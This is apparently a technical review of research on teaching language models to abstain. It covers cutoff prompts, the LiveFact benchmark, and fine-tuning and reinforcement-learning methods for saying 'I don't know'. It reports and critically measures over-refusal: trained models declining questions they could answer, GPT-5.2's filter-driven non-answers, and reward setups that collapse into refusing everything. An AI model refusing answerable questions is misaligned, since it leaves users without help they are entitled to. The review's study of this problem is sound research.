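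Tests of such a line also have to allow for noise. Many chat models receive the current date automatically in the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) varied only that date, between 2024 and 2026, on four standard tests whose answers don't depend on it. Changing from one date to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, and moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so accuracy changed by only about two points. The six models were small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Still, if a cutoff line changes 5% of a model's verdicts, the change may have nothing to do with the knowledge limit stated in the line.

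### Asking a model to know less

A harder test is to give the model a cutoff earlier than its real one. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) quotes a typical prompt, which gives the date on which "your memory ends" and instructs the model to assume it never learned anything later. If this worked, researchers could test forecasting or fake-news detection on old events whose outcomes the model has read about. The test also indicates whether a stated limit changes the knowledge a model uses or only how it describes that knowledge.

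*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether prompts could impose an earlier knowledge cutoff on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each question had two options, one that fit the imposed cutoff and one that fit the present. When a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who is president of the United States, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When a later event mattered only indirectly, they switched 19.2% of the time. For example, a model with an imposed cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that moved them to 2021 came after the cutoff. On these indirect questions, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 switched about 71% and 51% of the time, respectively.

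Switching between two options is easier than really setting knowledge aside. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked for knowledge that leaks into forecasts. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and others after. A model that gives an event probability *p* gets a Brier score of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 made their forecasts on the old questions worse, as it should. But it closed only 48% of the gap between those questions and the ones whose outcomes they really couldn't know.

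The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, did better, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier. On questions beyond both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The weak result on politics is discouraging for tests of fake-news detection, which tend to cover that subject.

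Reasoning models leaked more than the others here, although they were better at giving the older answer in the two-option test. Reasoning probably helps a model work out what someone in 2018 would have expected, without removing what it knows about 2021. The leak is hard to spot because about 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the imposed cutoff.

Qian and colleagues found an even sharper split between what models claim to know and how accurately they answer. They told models to answer as if on a past date, just before the figure in question came out, which changed how most models described their knowledge but hardly affected their accuracy. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy.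 DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, as its claims rose.

A model told its true cutoff has a much easier task, because it doesn't have to forget anything and only has to avoid denying events it can't have read about. The failures above therefore don't show that stating the true cutoff is useless, but they do show that a model's claim not to know something is weak evidence that it doesn't know it.

### LiveFact

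No prompt reliably makes a model forget, so a fair test of fake-news detection needs events from after the model's training. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 737 world news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about them, roughly a third each real, fake and ambiguous, and the researchers reviewed every claim. An ambiguous claim adds something unverifiable to a real event. One example is the claim that China postponed a spacecraft docking by 45 minutes to coincide with prime-time television news.

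With each claim, the model gets a sentence or two about the people and organisations involved, and a list of headlines with their sources and dates. The list ends three days before the event, on the day of the event, or three days after it. The researchers tested 22 models and included 18 of them in the main comparison.

They scored the answers in two modes. Classification mode uses the eventual verdict, so a claim that turned out to be true counts as real from the start. Inference mode uses only the evidence available so far, so the same claim counts as ambiguous until enough headlines have appeared. In November, inference mode labels 3,698 of the 4,392 claims ambiguous three days before the event, 1,598 on the day and 1,489 three days after.

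The researchers repeated the test on 4,222 claims from December with eight models. The table shows five of the models, plus a hypothetical one that labels every claim ambiguous. "Early" means three days before the event.

| Model | Early accuracy, eventual verdict | Early accuracy, evidence so far | Early macro-F1, evidence so far | Accuracy three days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.46% | 82.76% | 57.83% | 74.49% |
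| Qwen3-32B | 45.81% | 81.08% | 60.09% | 71.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.76% | 79.06% | 61.26% | 49.55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.18% | 62.65% | 52.25% | 80.53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.91% | 22.55% | 31.97% | 68.95% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 33.4% | 83.7% | 30.4% | 33.4% |

Xu and colleagues describe jumps like DeepSeek's, from 43% to 83%, as epistemic humility, because they say classification mode forces a verdict while inference mode allows models to answer that the evidence is insufficient. But the models probably behaved identically in both modes. Three days after the event, the December labels are the same in both modes, and so is each of the eight models' scores, to two decimal places. We would expect this if the researchers had scored one set of answers against two answer keys. DeepSeek's early score would then have nearly doubled only because the key changed.

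### How much of the score is discernment

A model that always answered "ambiguous" would score 84% in both months, and no model in either test beat that. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore achieve high early accuracy without distinguishing between claims, so they also publish macro-F1, which averages the scores for the three labels. Each label's score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) and recall (the share of claims with that label that the model finds). Always answering "ambiguous" would score 91% on that label and zero on the other two, for an average of about 30%.

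DeepSeek's 58% is far better than that, so it doesn't give every claim the same answer. If it did about equally well on real and fake claims, its results can be roughly estimated from the two scores and the label counts. It gave the right verdict on about 40% of the 689 December claims that early evidence settled, and a premature verdict on about 9% of the other 3,533. A model that gave as many definite verdicts, but on randomly chosen claims, would have an accuracy of 74% and a macro-F1 of 33%.

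If the scores are bell-shaped, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. DeepSeek can tell to a useful extent whether the evidence settles a claim, about as well as models of that period could tell whether they knew a fact. Qwen3-32B performs similarly, giving the right verdict on about half of the settled claims and a premature verdict on about 13% of the rest.

By the same reconstruction, roughly four in five of DeepSeek's early definite verdicts matched the eventual label. It had no evidence for many of them, so it was probably guessing from how plausible the claims sounded. The fake claims may be easy to recognise by their style, because o4-mini was prompted to include fabricated numbers and quotes. Inference mode counts these guesses as errors, which is right for a tool that is supposed to check evidence.

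How readily a model answers "ambiguous" has little to do with how well it checks claims. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same accuracy with full evidence, 69% and 71%, but early on they score 23% and 81%. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest early macro-F1 in the table, although it gets only half of the claims right with full evidence. Qwen3-235B, the best of the five with full evidence, gives a verdict too soon much more often than DeepSeek does.

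Familiar names seem to encourage premature verdicts in at least one model. In a second version of the November test, which used fictional names for people, organisations and places, Qwen3-30B's early accuracy in inference mode rose from 65% to 82%, and its macro-F1 from 55% to 63%. This fits the circuit Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off the default refusal. Two smaller models hardly changed, though, so the effect may be specific to Qwen3-30B.

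Stronger models can err in the other direction. Xu and colleagues examined GPT-5.2's answers to the 1,390 fake claims that headlines from the day of the event were enough to refute. It called 83% of them fake and three real. It labelled 147 ambiguous and gave no answer to 83 claims, apparently because of safety filters. Almost all of its errors on these claims were therefore over-refusals. The breakdown leaves out the real claims, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 makes the Maduro error.

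Some of those 147 refusals look defensible. One claim was that an American diplomat had privately demanded the release of exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage didn't clearly corroborate this. The researchers marked the answer wrong because they read the evidence as contradicting the claim, but headlines can rarely rule out a private demand. If other fake claims are like this one, GPT-5.2's real over-refusal rate is lower than the published figures.

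### The missing experiment

LiveFact gave every model the same standard prompt, so it can't show whether stating the model's limits would have changed the results. No published study seems to have added such a statement to a fake-news prompt and measured both hallucination and accuracy across several models.

The experiment would take few resources. It would give each model true and false claims about events from before and after its cutoff, with and without a line stating the cutoff and today's date. For claims from after the cutoff, a good line should make the model answer "not enough information" instead of confidently denying the claim or inventing a confirmation. For older claims, it should leave the verdicts unchanged. GPT-5 tends to disclaim knowledge of facts that it can identify correctly, which suggests that a cutoff line would do the most harm on older claims. The results from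 Vietnam suggest placing the date next to the claim.

### What readers make of "unsure"

An abstention prevents a false statement, but it can still mislead readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which participants judged political headlines, some of them with fact checks from ChatGPT. Although ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, its fact checks did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact checks did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

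That last effect could have a rational explanation. Suppose a checker labels 90% of false headlines "false" and the other 10% "unsure", and also labels half of true headlines "unsure". With equal numbers of true and false headlines, five out of six "unsure" verdicts would be on true ones. A reader who has noticed this would be sensible to treat "unsure" as a mild endorsement, but would be wrong about the false headlines that got that label. GPT-5.2's "ambiguous" verdicts on about 11% of the fake claims in LiveFact could mislead readers in the same way.

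The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and the effect rests on at most a tenth of the false headlines, so its size may not carry over to current systems. Later work reports more positive results for model-assisted fact-checking in general. In a human study in *CANDY*, Guo and colleagues found that people from a range of educational backgrounds checked claims faster and more accurately with a model's help, but they didn't isolate the effect of "unsure" verdicts.

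The reason given for the doubt may also matter. Readers who see "My information ends in September 2024" can tell that the verdict has no bearing on whether yesterday's news is true, while those who see only "unsure" may think the model examined the evidence and found it mixed. Either answer would be better than a flat denial of a true event such as Maduro's capture. CJR fears that such a denial could persuade users that the accurate reports they had read were an attempt to manipulate them.

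## Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can make a model decline questions without a reminder in the prompt. Developers need training questions labelled by whether that particular model knows the answer, and most of the method's problems come from those labels.

### Relabelling the failures

Researchers sort thousands of questions by whether the model answers them correctly. They then fine-tune the model to give the correct answer to the questions it got right and to say "I don't know" to the rest.

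*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* samples ten answers per question and trains the model to answer only if the share of correct answers reaches a cut-off. If 4 of the 10 are correct, the model learns to answer the question with a cut-off of 0.4 and to decline it with a cut-off of 0.5. If researchers sample only one answer, the label depends on chance, and two questions that the model gets right 40% of the time will get opposite labels 48% of the time.

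The cut-off also works as a hidden penalty for errors. In the strictest setting, a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, this happens with probability *p*¹⁰, which is above one half only when *p* is above 93%. A model that learned these labels perfectly and always gave the more likely response would therefore answer only when its chance of being right was at least 93%. That is the right policy if a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and an error loses about 14, which is a harsher penalty than any Kalai and colleagues tested.

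With this strictest setting, Llama 2 7B was tested on questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. It answered 28.6% correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and declined the other 65.4%. It declined 43% of the questions it had previously got right in all ten attempts. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a fall in accuracy from 45% to 29%. But 45% is the share of questions that the original model got right every time, so its accuracy was probably higher, and the loss larger. In that paper's own test, the same model got 54% of TriviaQA questions right.

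*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* addresses this with a second round of training on pairs of responses. The model is trained to prefer the right answer over "I don't know" when it knows the answer, and "I don't know" over its wrong answer when it doesn't. This raised the share of right answers to 39.3%. It also raised the number of unknown questions the model attempted from 9 to 16 per hundred, so errors very likely rose too. A larger model also helped. Llama 2 70B, with only the basic training, got 57.8% right and 8.7% wrong.

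### R-Tuning and the choice of baseline

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential version of this procedure. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it because of its "broad adoption". The main version keeps every answer in the training data and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answers to unknown questions with expressions of ignorance, as most later work does. The table shows that variant's results for LLaMA 13B, calculated from the published answer rates. ParaRel asks for simple facts, such as a person's citizenship. "Other subjects" are subjects absent from the training data.

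| Questions | Original, right / wrong | Ordinary fine-tuning, right / wrong | Refusal training, right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 41.5 / 58.5 | 66.5 / 33.5 | 38.3 / 5.7 / 56.0 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 34.5 / 65.5 | 41.8 / 58.2 | 23.0 / 7.2 / 69.8 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 41.4 / 58.6 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 24.4 / 18.1 / 57.5 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 47.6 / 52.4 | 51.2 / 48.8 | 32.5 / 15.8 / 51.7 |

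In the first row, the refusal-trained model declined 56 questions per hundred, including at least 22 that a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data could answer. The ordinarily trained model got 66.5 per hundred right, and at most 44 of those can be among the questions the refusal-trained model attempted. The loss looks much smaller in comparison with the original model, which got only 7 of the 56 declined questions right. Zhang and colleagues emphasize accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which leaves out this loss.

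*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) made over-refusal part of the score. It compares each response before and after training and computes

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

where prudence is the share of questions the model can't answer that it declines, and over-conservativeness is the share of questions it could originally answer that it now declines. Declining at random raises both by the same amount, so it scores 50% however often the model declines. The reference point is still the model before training, though, so the score would count only 7 of those 56 refusals as mistakes.

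### Why the labels cause over-refusal

The ParaRel result is an example of labels going out of date during fine-tuning. Researchers label a question "unknown" when the original model fails it, but fine-tuning can teach the model to express facts it had stored but couldn't produce. Because the target is still "I don't know", the model learns to decline questions it could now answer. Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic conflict. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well, its results improved on 69% of the questions it had previously got right less than half the time. Not all of those answers became reliable, but the labels based on the original model were clearly out of date.

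They call the other cause static conflict. Two questions can produce nearly identical internal states in the model and still get opposite labels, because the model happened to answer one correctly and the other incorrectly. The model can learn from such pairs only that questions of this kind often call for a refusal, so it also declines the ones it could answer.

The mix of training examples matters too. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every answer, although Llama 3 8B originally got about two TriviaQA questions right for each one wrong. Their ratio of refusals to answers was therefore about eight times that of a natural sample. A model that learned these proportions exactly would decline unless its confidence was at least about 89%.

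Their remedy, CRaFT, starts with the short round of training just described. It discards the "unknown" questions on which the model didn't get worse, since their labels may go out of date. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown ones with the least certain. The table shows the shares of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. The model's training included other questions from MMLU and TriviaQA, but none from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

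| Questions | Original | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | Basic fine-tuning | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0.1 | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 | 31.1 / 38.6 / 30.3 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

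Zhu and colleagues propose a score for such results that simplifies to

right − wrong × (original right / original wrong)

This is one of the better measures in the field because declining at random scores zero. On MMLU, basic fine-tuning scores 20 and CRaFT scores 34, but CRaFT also declines far more often. If we treat each trained model as a filter on the original answers and assume bell-shaped confidence scores, the AUROC is 0.82 for basic fine-tuning and 0.84 for CRaFT. Most of the gain therefore comes from a higher confidence threshold for answering. CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, yet on both familiar datasets it keeps fewer right answers than the method it improves on.

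Fine-tuning can improve discrimination as well as caution, at least on the kind of question in the training data. By the same calculation, basic fine-tuning reaches an AUROC of 0.82 on MMLU and 0.70 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for the instruction in the prompt.

The benefit disappears on Natural Questions, where basic fine-tuning cut right and wrong answers by 57% each, as random refusals would, and did worse than the prompt. Refusals don't account for all of the lost right answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on TriviaQA with all the answers left in place, its accuracy on Natural Questions still fell from 40.3% to 21.0%.

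### A token for not knowing

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoid labelled questions altogether. They add one new token, the IDK token, to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Normally the training target is the word that actually comes next. Here, when the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves to the IDK token. The share that moves is

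*λ* = ½ × (1 − *p*(right word) / *p*(top word))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 30%. Then *λ* is 0.25, and the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If "France" is the top prediction, *λ* is zero. Training recalculates *λ* at every step, so the targets always reflect the model's current predictions.

The factor of ½ ensures that the training target never gives IDK more probability than the right word. Another term penalises the model for putting any probability on IDK when its prediction is right. Without these safeguards, the model learned to predict IDK almost everywhere.

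The researchers trained Mistral 7B in this way on a billion tokens and tested it by having it complete factual sentences. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Questions | Before, right / wrong | After, right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 48.0 | 52.0 / 19.7 / 28.3 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 / 28.8 | 65.5 / 8.5 / 26.0 |
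| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 / 54.2 | 44.3 / 17.2 / 38.5 |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 51.9 | 40.6 / 16.5 / 42.9 |
| PopQA | 35.5 / 64.5 | 20.5 / 5.7 / 73.8 |

Cohen and colleagues report "only a small loss of encoded knowledge", which is fair for TriviaQA and SQuAD but not for PopQA, where the model lost 42% of its correct answers. It also avoided 59 errors per hundred PopQA questions, so most users would still accept the loss.

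These are the best results in this section, though a method that required no training came close. The researchers also sampled several answers from the original Mistral and had it decline when no group of similar answers held a majority. This gave 52.5% right and 24.1% wrong on TriviaQA, and 20.4% right and 9.3% wrong on PopQA. The IDK token does slightly better and needs only one answer per question, which saves considerable compute at scale.

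The method has some limits. Training failed on two models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, and at one point the larger one got nothing right. The IDK token is likely to appear somewhere in a long text, so the researchers ignored it when they tested summaries. Much ordinary text has no single correct next word, so they suggest applying the method only to words such as names, where a prediction can be factually wrong.

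### Labels from the model's own confidence

*Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoKE, a method that labels questions as "known" or "unknown" without an answer key. The model answers each TriviaQA training question, and CoKE measures its confidence as the probability of the least likely token in the answer. CoKE labels the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence "unknown" and the 20% with the highest "known". It discards the other 70%, where a label would be least reliable.

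CoKE then trains the model on three prompts about the same fact. In one, the model is asked beforehand whether it knows which country has the panda as its national animal. In another it is simply asked the question, and in the last it is asked whether it is sure that the answer is China. The training objective also penalizes differences between the three, based on the squared gaps between the probabilities of the corresponding responses. CoKE changes only the model's attention weights, because earlier work found that facts are mostly stored in other layers. This is meant to teach the model to express its limits without changing what it knows, which should also keep the labels current.

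The next table compares CoKE with relabelling by correctness for Llama 2 7B. It shows the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. These shares are reconstructed on the assumption that training turned some answers into refusals but made no wrong answer right and no right answer wrong.

| Questions | Original | Labels from correctness | CoKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 45 / 55 / 0 | 37 / 12 / 51 | 34 / 14 / 51 |
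| Natural Questions | 17 / 83 / 0 | 8 / 10 / 82 | 9 / 13 / 77 |
| PopQA | 22 / 78 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 74 | 15 / 13 / 71 |

CoKE is a little worse on familiar questions and a little better on unfamiliar ones. The argument for it is that a model's own signals generalise better than correctness labels, but the evidence is mixed. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the two methods tie on Natural Questions, and CoKE does much worse on TriviaQA.

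The three ways of asking had a clearer effect on consistency. The share of TriviaQA questions that got compatible responses all three ways rose from 53% to 85%. Without the penalty for differences, the share fell to 42%, although the model declined to answer about as accurately. So a model can become good at declining without being able to say beforehand whether it knows the answer.

### GeoDe and the gray zone

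An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's internal state to find facts mislabeled as known or unknown. A lucky guess gets an unknown fact labeled "known", and a right answer in an unexpected format can get a known fact labeled "unknown". Both errors do the most damage where the model is unsure, which the researchers call the gray zone.

Their method, GeoDe, first has the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A probe then learns to separate the known from the unknown using the model's internal state **x**, read either at the last token of the question or after the answer. The probe amounts to a flat boundary through the space of internal states, and each question lies at a distance of

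*d* = |**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖

from it, where **w** and *b* define the boundary. GeoDe measures this distance for the remaining 77,000 or so questions and keeps the quarter that lie farthest out. It labels each of these by the side of the boundary it falls on and fine-tunes the model on the result.

A question's distance from the boundary is a good guide to the quality of its label. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so the model's internal states contained almost no usable information about whether it would answer correctly. The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on equal-sized samples of questions at different distances from the boundary. They measured a combined score that balances answering known questions against declining unknown ones. On TriviaQA, this score was 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter, 74.6 on a middle quarter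 and 73.2 on the nearest.

A simpler filter gives about half the benefit. Plain R-Tuning scored 75.0, and keeping only the questions the model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten raised this to 76.2. GeoDe's score fell to 68.1 when it kept only the farthest 6% of the questions, so discarding too many also hurts.

An and colleagues don't publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for their main test, but their scores and the original accuracies allow an estimate. The estimate also depends on how often fine-tuning turned a right answer into a wrong one, which they don't report, so the ranges below assume between 0 and 3 such cases per hundred questions. The ranges are for Llama 3 8B, with the probe reading only the question.

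| Questions | Original, right / wrong | R-Tuning, right / wrong / declined | GeoDe, right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 65.6 / 34.4 | 43–48 / 3–10 / 43–54 | 47–52 / 3–11 / 36–50 |
| Natural Questions | 40.9 / 59.1 | 14–16 / 4–10 / 74–82 | 17–20 / 6–12 / 68–77 |
| SciQ (school science) | 72.5 / 27.5 | 41–44 / 3–9 / 48–56 | 57–61 / 10–16 / 23–33 |
| SimpleQA | 6.8 / 93.2 | about 1 / 1–8 / 91–98 | 1–2 / 4–10 / 88–95 |

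For Llama, GeoDe recovers some of the right answers that R-Tuning loses, especially on SciQ, but it also makes more errors. The estimates imply that AUROC rises by less than 0.02 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so GeoDe mainly lowers an overly strict threshold for answering. The gain is more convincing for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, where GeoDe keeps about as many right answers as R-Tuning and makes roughly two fewer errors per hundred questions, a rise in AUROC of about 0.03.

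Over-refusal remains severe even with GeoDe. Llama loses at least a fifth of its right answers on TriviaQA and, by these estimates, more than half on Natural Questions. Cleaner training data can't do much about this, because users will still ask gray-zone questions, and the model's internal signal is too weak to separate the ones it can answer from the ones it can't.

An and colleagues report the full shares of right and wrong answers for questions that come with a passage containing the answer. The original model got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. R-Tuning got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong, and GeoDe, with the probe also reading the answer, got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. Compared with R-Tuning, GeoDe reduced wrong answers by a further 2.6 percentage points but right answers by a further 5.2. With a distracting passage added, GeoDe did better than R-Tuning on both measures, with 53.4% right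 and 13.0% wrong against 50.4% and 15.3%.

They concede that this kind of fine-tuning "inherently risks over-abstention". In a separate experiment, they varied the share of known questions in the training data, and right and wrong answers rose together. They suggest building uncertainty into pretraining, which is roughly what the IDK token does. Another way to deal with outdated labels is to keep updating them during training, as reinforcement learning can.

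### Does declining transfer?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Part of their evidence is that LLaMA 13B refused 96–98% of unanswerable questions from three other datasets after R-Tuning, compared with 2–12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of these questions are about invented creatures, and others contradict common sense.

The researchers used only unanswerable questions from those collections, so a model that had just become more likely to refuse would also do well. Questions about invented things are also easy to decline. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, a line in the prompt alone made Llama 2 7B decline 92% of questions about made-up entities, and fine-tuning raised this to 98%. An and colleagues found that models declined such questions more often than unanswerable ones about real things, and suggest that familiar names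 make a model overconfident.

A fairer test also includes questions that the model should answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions to compare several ways of matching training data to a model's knowledge. The variant that caught the most unanswerable questions also refused to answer ordinary factual questions most often, so a lower threshold for refusing may explain much of its success.

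Models trained to refuse on one kind of hallucination don't reliably refuse on another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on real associations with the subject, such as naming a city where someone lived instead of their birthplace, from errors with no such basis. Models trained to refuse on the baseless errors refused on only 28% of the association-based ones. Training directly on association-based errors raised this to just 33%. Inside the model, these errors look much like the recall of a true fact, and their patterns vary by subject, so they have little in common for fine-tuning to use.

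## Reinforcement learning that rewards declining to answer

Reinforcement learning avoids the outdated labels of fine-tuning because a grader keeps scoring the model's new answers. The hard part is choosing scores that favor declining only on questions the model would get wrong.

### How the reward changes the model

Most of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of responses, usually between 8 and 32. A grader, often another language model, compares each response with the reference answer and gives it a reward. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage:

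advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then generates the next group of responses.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so training discourages declining as much as being wrong. For example, in a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two refusals, the average reward is 0.25, and the errors and refusals are equally far below it. But if a group has no right answer, all its rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on Natural Questions (NQ), and the model soon stopped declining altogether. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 56%, and it got the other 44% wrong.

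*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the net score with *L* = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right, *p*, is above 50%.

### Learning to decline everything

On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, answering earns −0.6 on average and declining earns 0, so declining is the better choice at its current accuracy. But the model's gains on NQ suggest that with practice it might have learned to get the question right far more often, and it never gets that practice if it learns to decline first.

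The problem gets worse as the model declines more often. If all eight responses attempt such a question, the group contains no right answer 17% of the time. If four of them decline, this rises to 41%, and if six decline, to 64%. In a group with only errors and refusals, every refusal has a positive advantage, so the model declines more next time. Once all eight responses are refusals, the rewards are equal and learning stops. Gao and colleagues found that most of the groups that affect how often a model declines contained only errors and refusals. With the smallest of their three batch sizes, Llama quickly reached 100% refusals.

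A milder penalty would do little to prevent this, because when a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. If three of eight responses decline and five are wrong, the refusals get an advantage of +1.29 and the errors get −0.77, whether an error loses 0.1 points or 9.

A poor grader can cause the same collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule, the trained model answered almost no questions correctly, got 3.6% of them wrong and declined the rest. The rule presumably marked correct answers as wrong when their wording differed from the reference answer.

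Collapse isn't inevitable, though. When Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model on CRAG, another set of factual questions, it still attempted 75% of NQ questions from memory. Gao and colleagues trained it on NQ itself with the same three rewards, and their version attempted only 46%.

### KARL's two stages

KARL estimates the knowledge boundary afresh each time the model writes a group of eight responses. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer. The rewards depend on this estimate:

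| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eight is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | – | +1 | −1 |

This rule sets a lower confidence threshold than TruthRL's. Answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, while declining earns +1 only if none of the other seven responses is right. If all seven attempt the question, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)⁷, or above about 20%. If each of them declines half the time, the threshold is about 31%. KARL should therefore keep more right answers than TruthRL even if it is no better at recognising errors.

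These rewards alone would still lead the model to decline too early, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the plain reward of 1 or 0, and the model learns nothing from a group without a right answer. The other half use KARL's rewards, so that the model continues to decline some questions. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's rewards.

The mixture of rewards affects the result. Llama got 36.0% of NQ questions right when trained with KARL's rewards throughout, fewer than before training. When the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped declining and never started again, because its samples no longer contained refusals to reinforce. Training on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time also failed, producing a model that declined 0.5% of NQ questions and got 51% wrong.

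### Lucky guesses and the "any of 16" rule

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with 16 responses per question. In each response, the model reasons to a draft answer, writes a reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then answers or declines. One reward encourages reflections that judge the draft correctly. Another rewards declining if none of the 16 final answers is right and penalises declining if any is.

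A single lucky guess therefore makes declining look like a mistake. The chance that a question passes the test is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

where *K* is the number of responses. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time passes in 56% of groups of 16, and one that it gets right 10% of the time passes in 81%. With KARL's groups of eight, the figures are 34% and 57%. A model that picks blindly from four options passes 99% of the time with 16 responses, and on yes-or-no questions it practically always passes.

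REIN reduces the problem of lucky guesses by training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose numerical answers are hard to guess. The rule would be almost useless for training on yes-or-no questions. Larger groups of responses let through more lucky guesses, while smaller groups miss more of what the model knows. When KARL used four responses instead of eight, accuracy on NQ fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

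Failing the test doesn't prove ignorance either. If none of 16 responses is right, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues checked REIN's refusals against 64 new responses per question. Depending on the dataset, 17–22% of the refusals were on questions the model got right at least once.

The rest of REIN's reward also favours answering. A right answer earns 8 points for accuracy and 4 under the "any of 16" rule, while declining earns at most 4. If a wrong answer earns nothing, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above about 4%. That suits someone who would rather have a doubtful answer than none, but it is poorly suited to medical questions.

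### CalibraRL's graded reward

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, count how many attempts are right instead of asking whether any is. Their model answers with the help of five retrieved Wikipedia passages and writes 32 responses per question. Let *q* be the probability, given those responses, that the model gets the question right less than half the time when it answers. *CalibraRL* computes *q* by starting with every success rate equally likely and updating on the counts of right and wrong answers. The reward for declining is

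0.5 × (2*q* − 1)

Suppose a group has one right answer, seven wrong ones and 24 refusals. Then *q* is 0.98 and each refusal gets a reward of 0.48, although the "any right" rule would penalise all of them. With seven right answers and one wrong one, each refusal gets −0.48.

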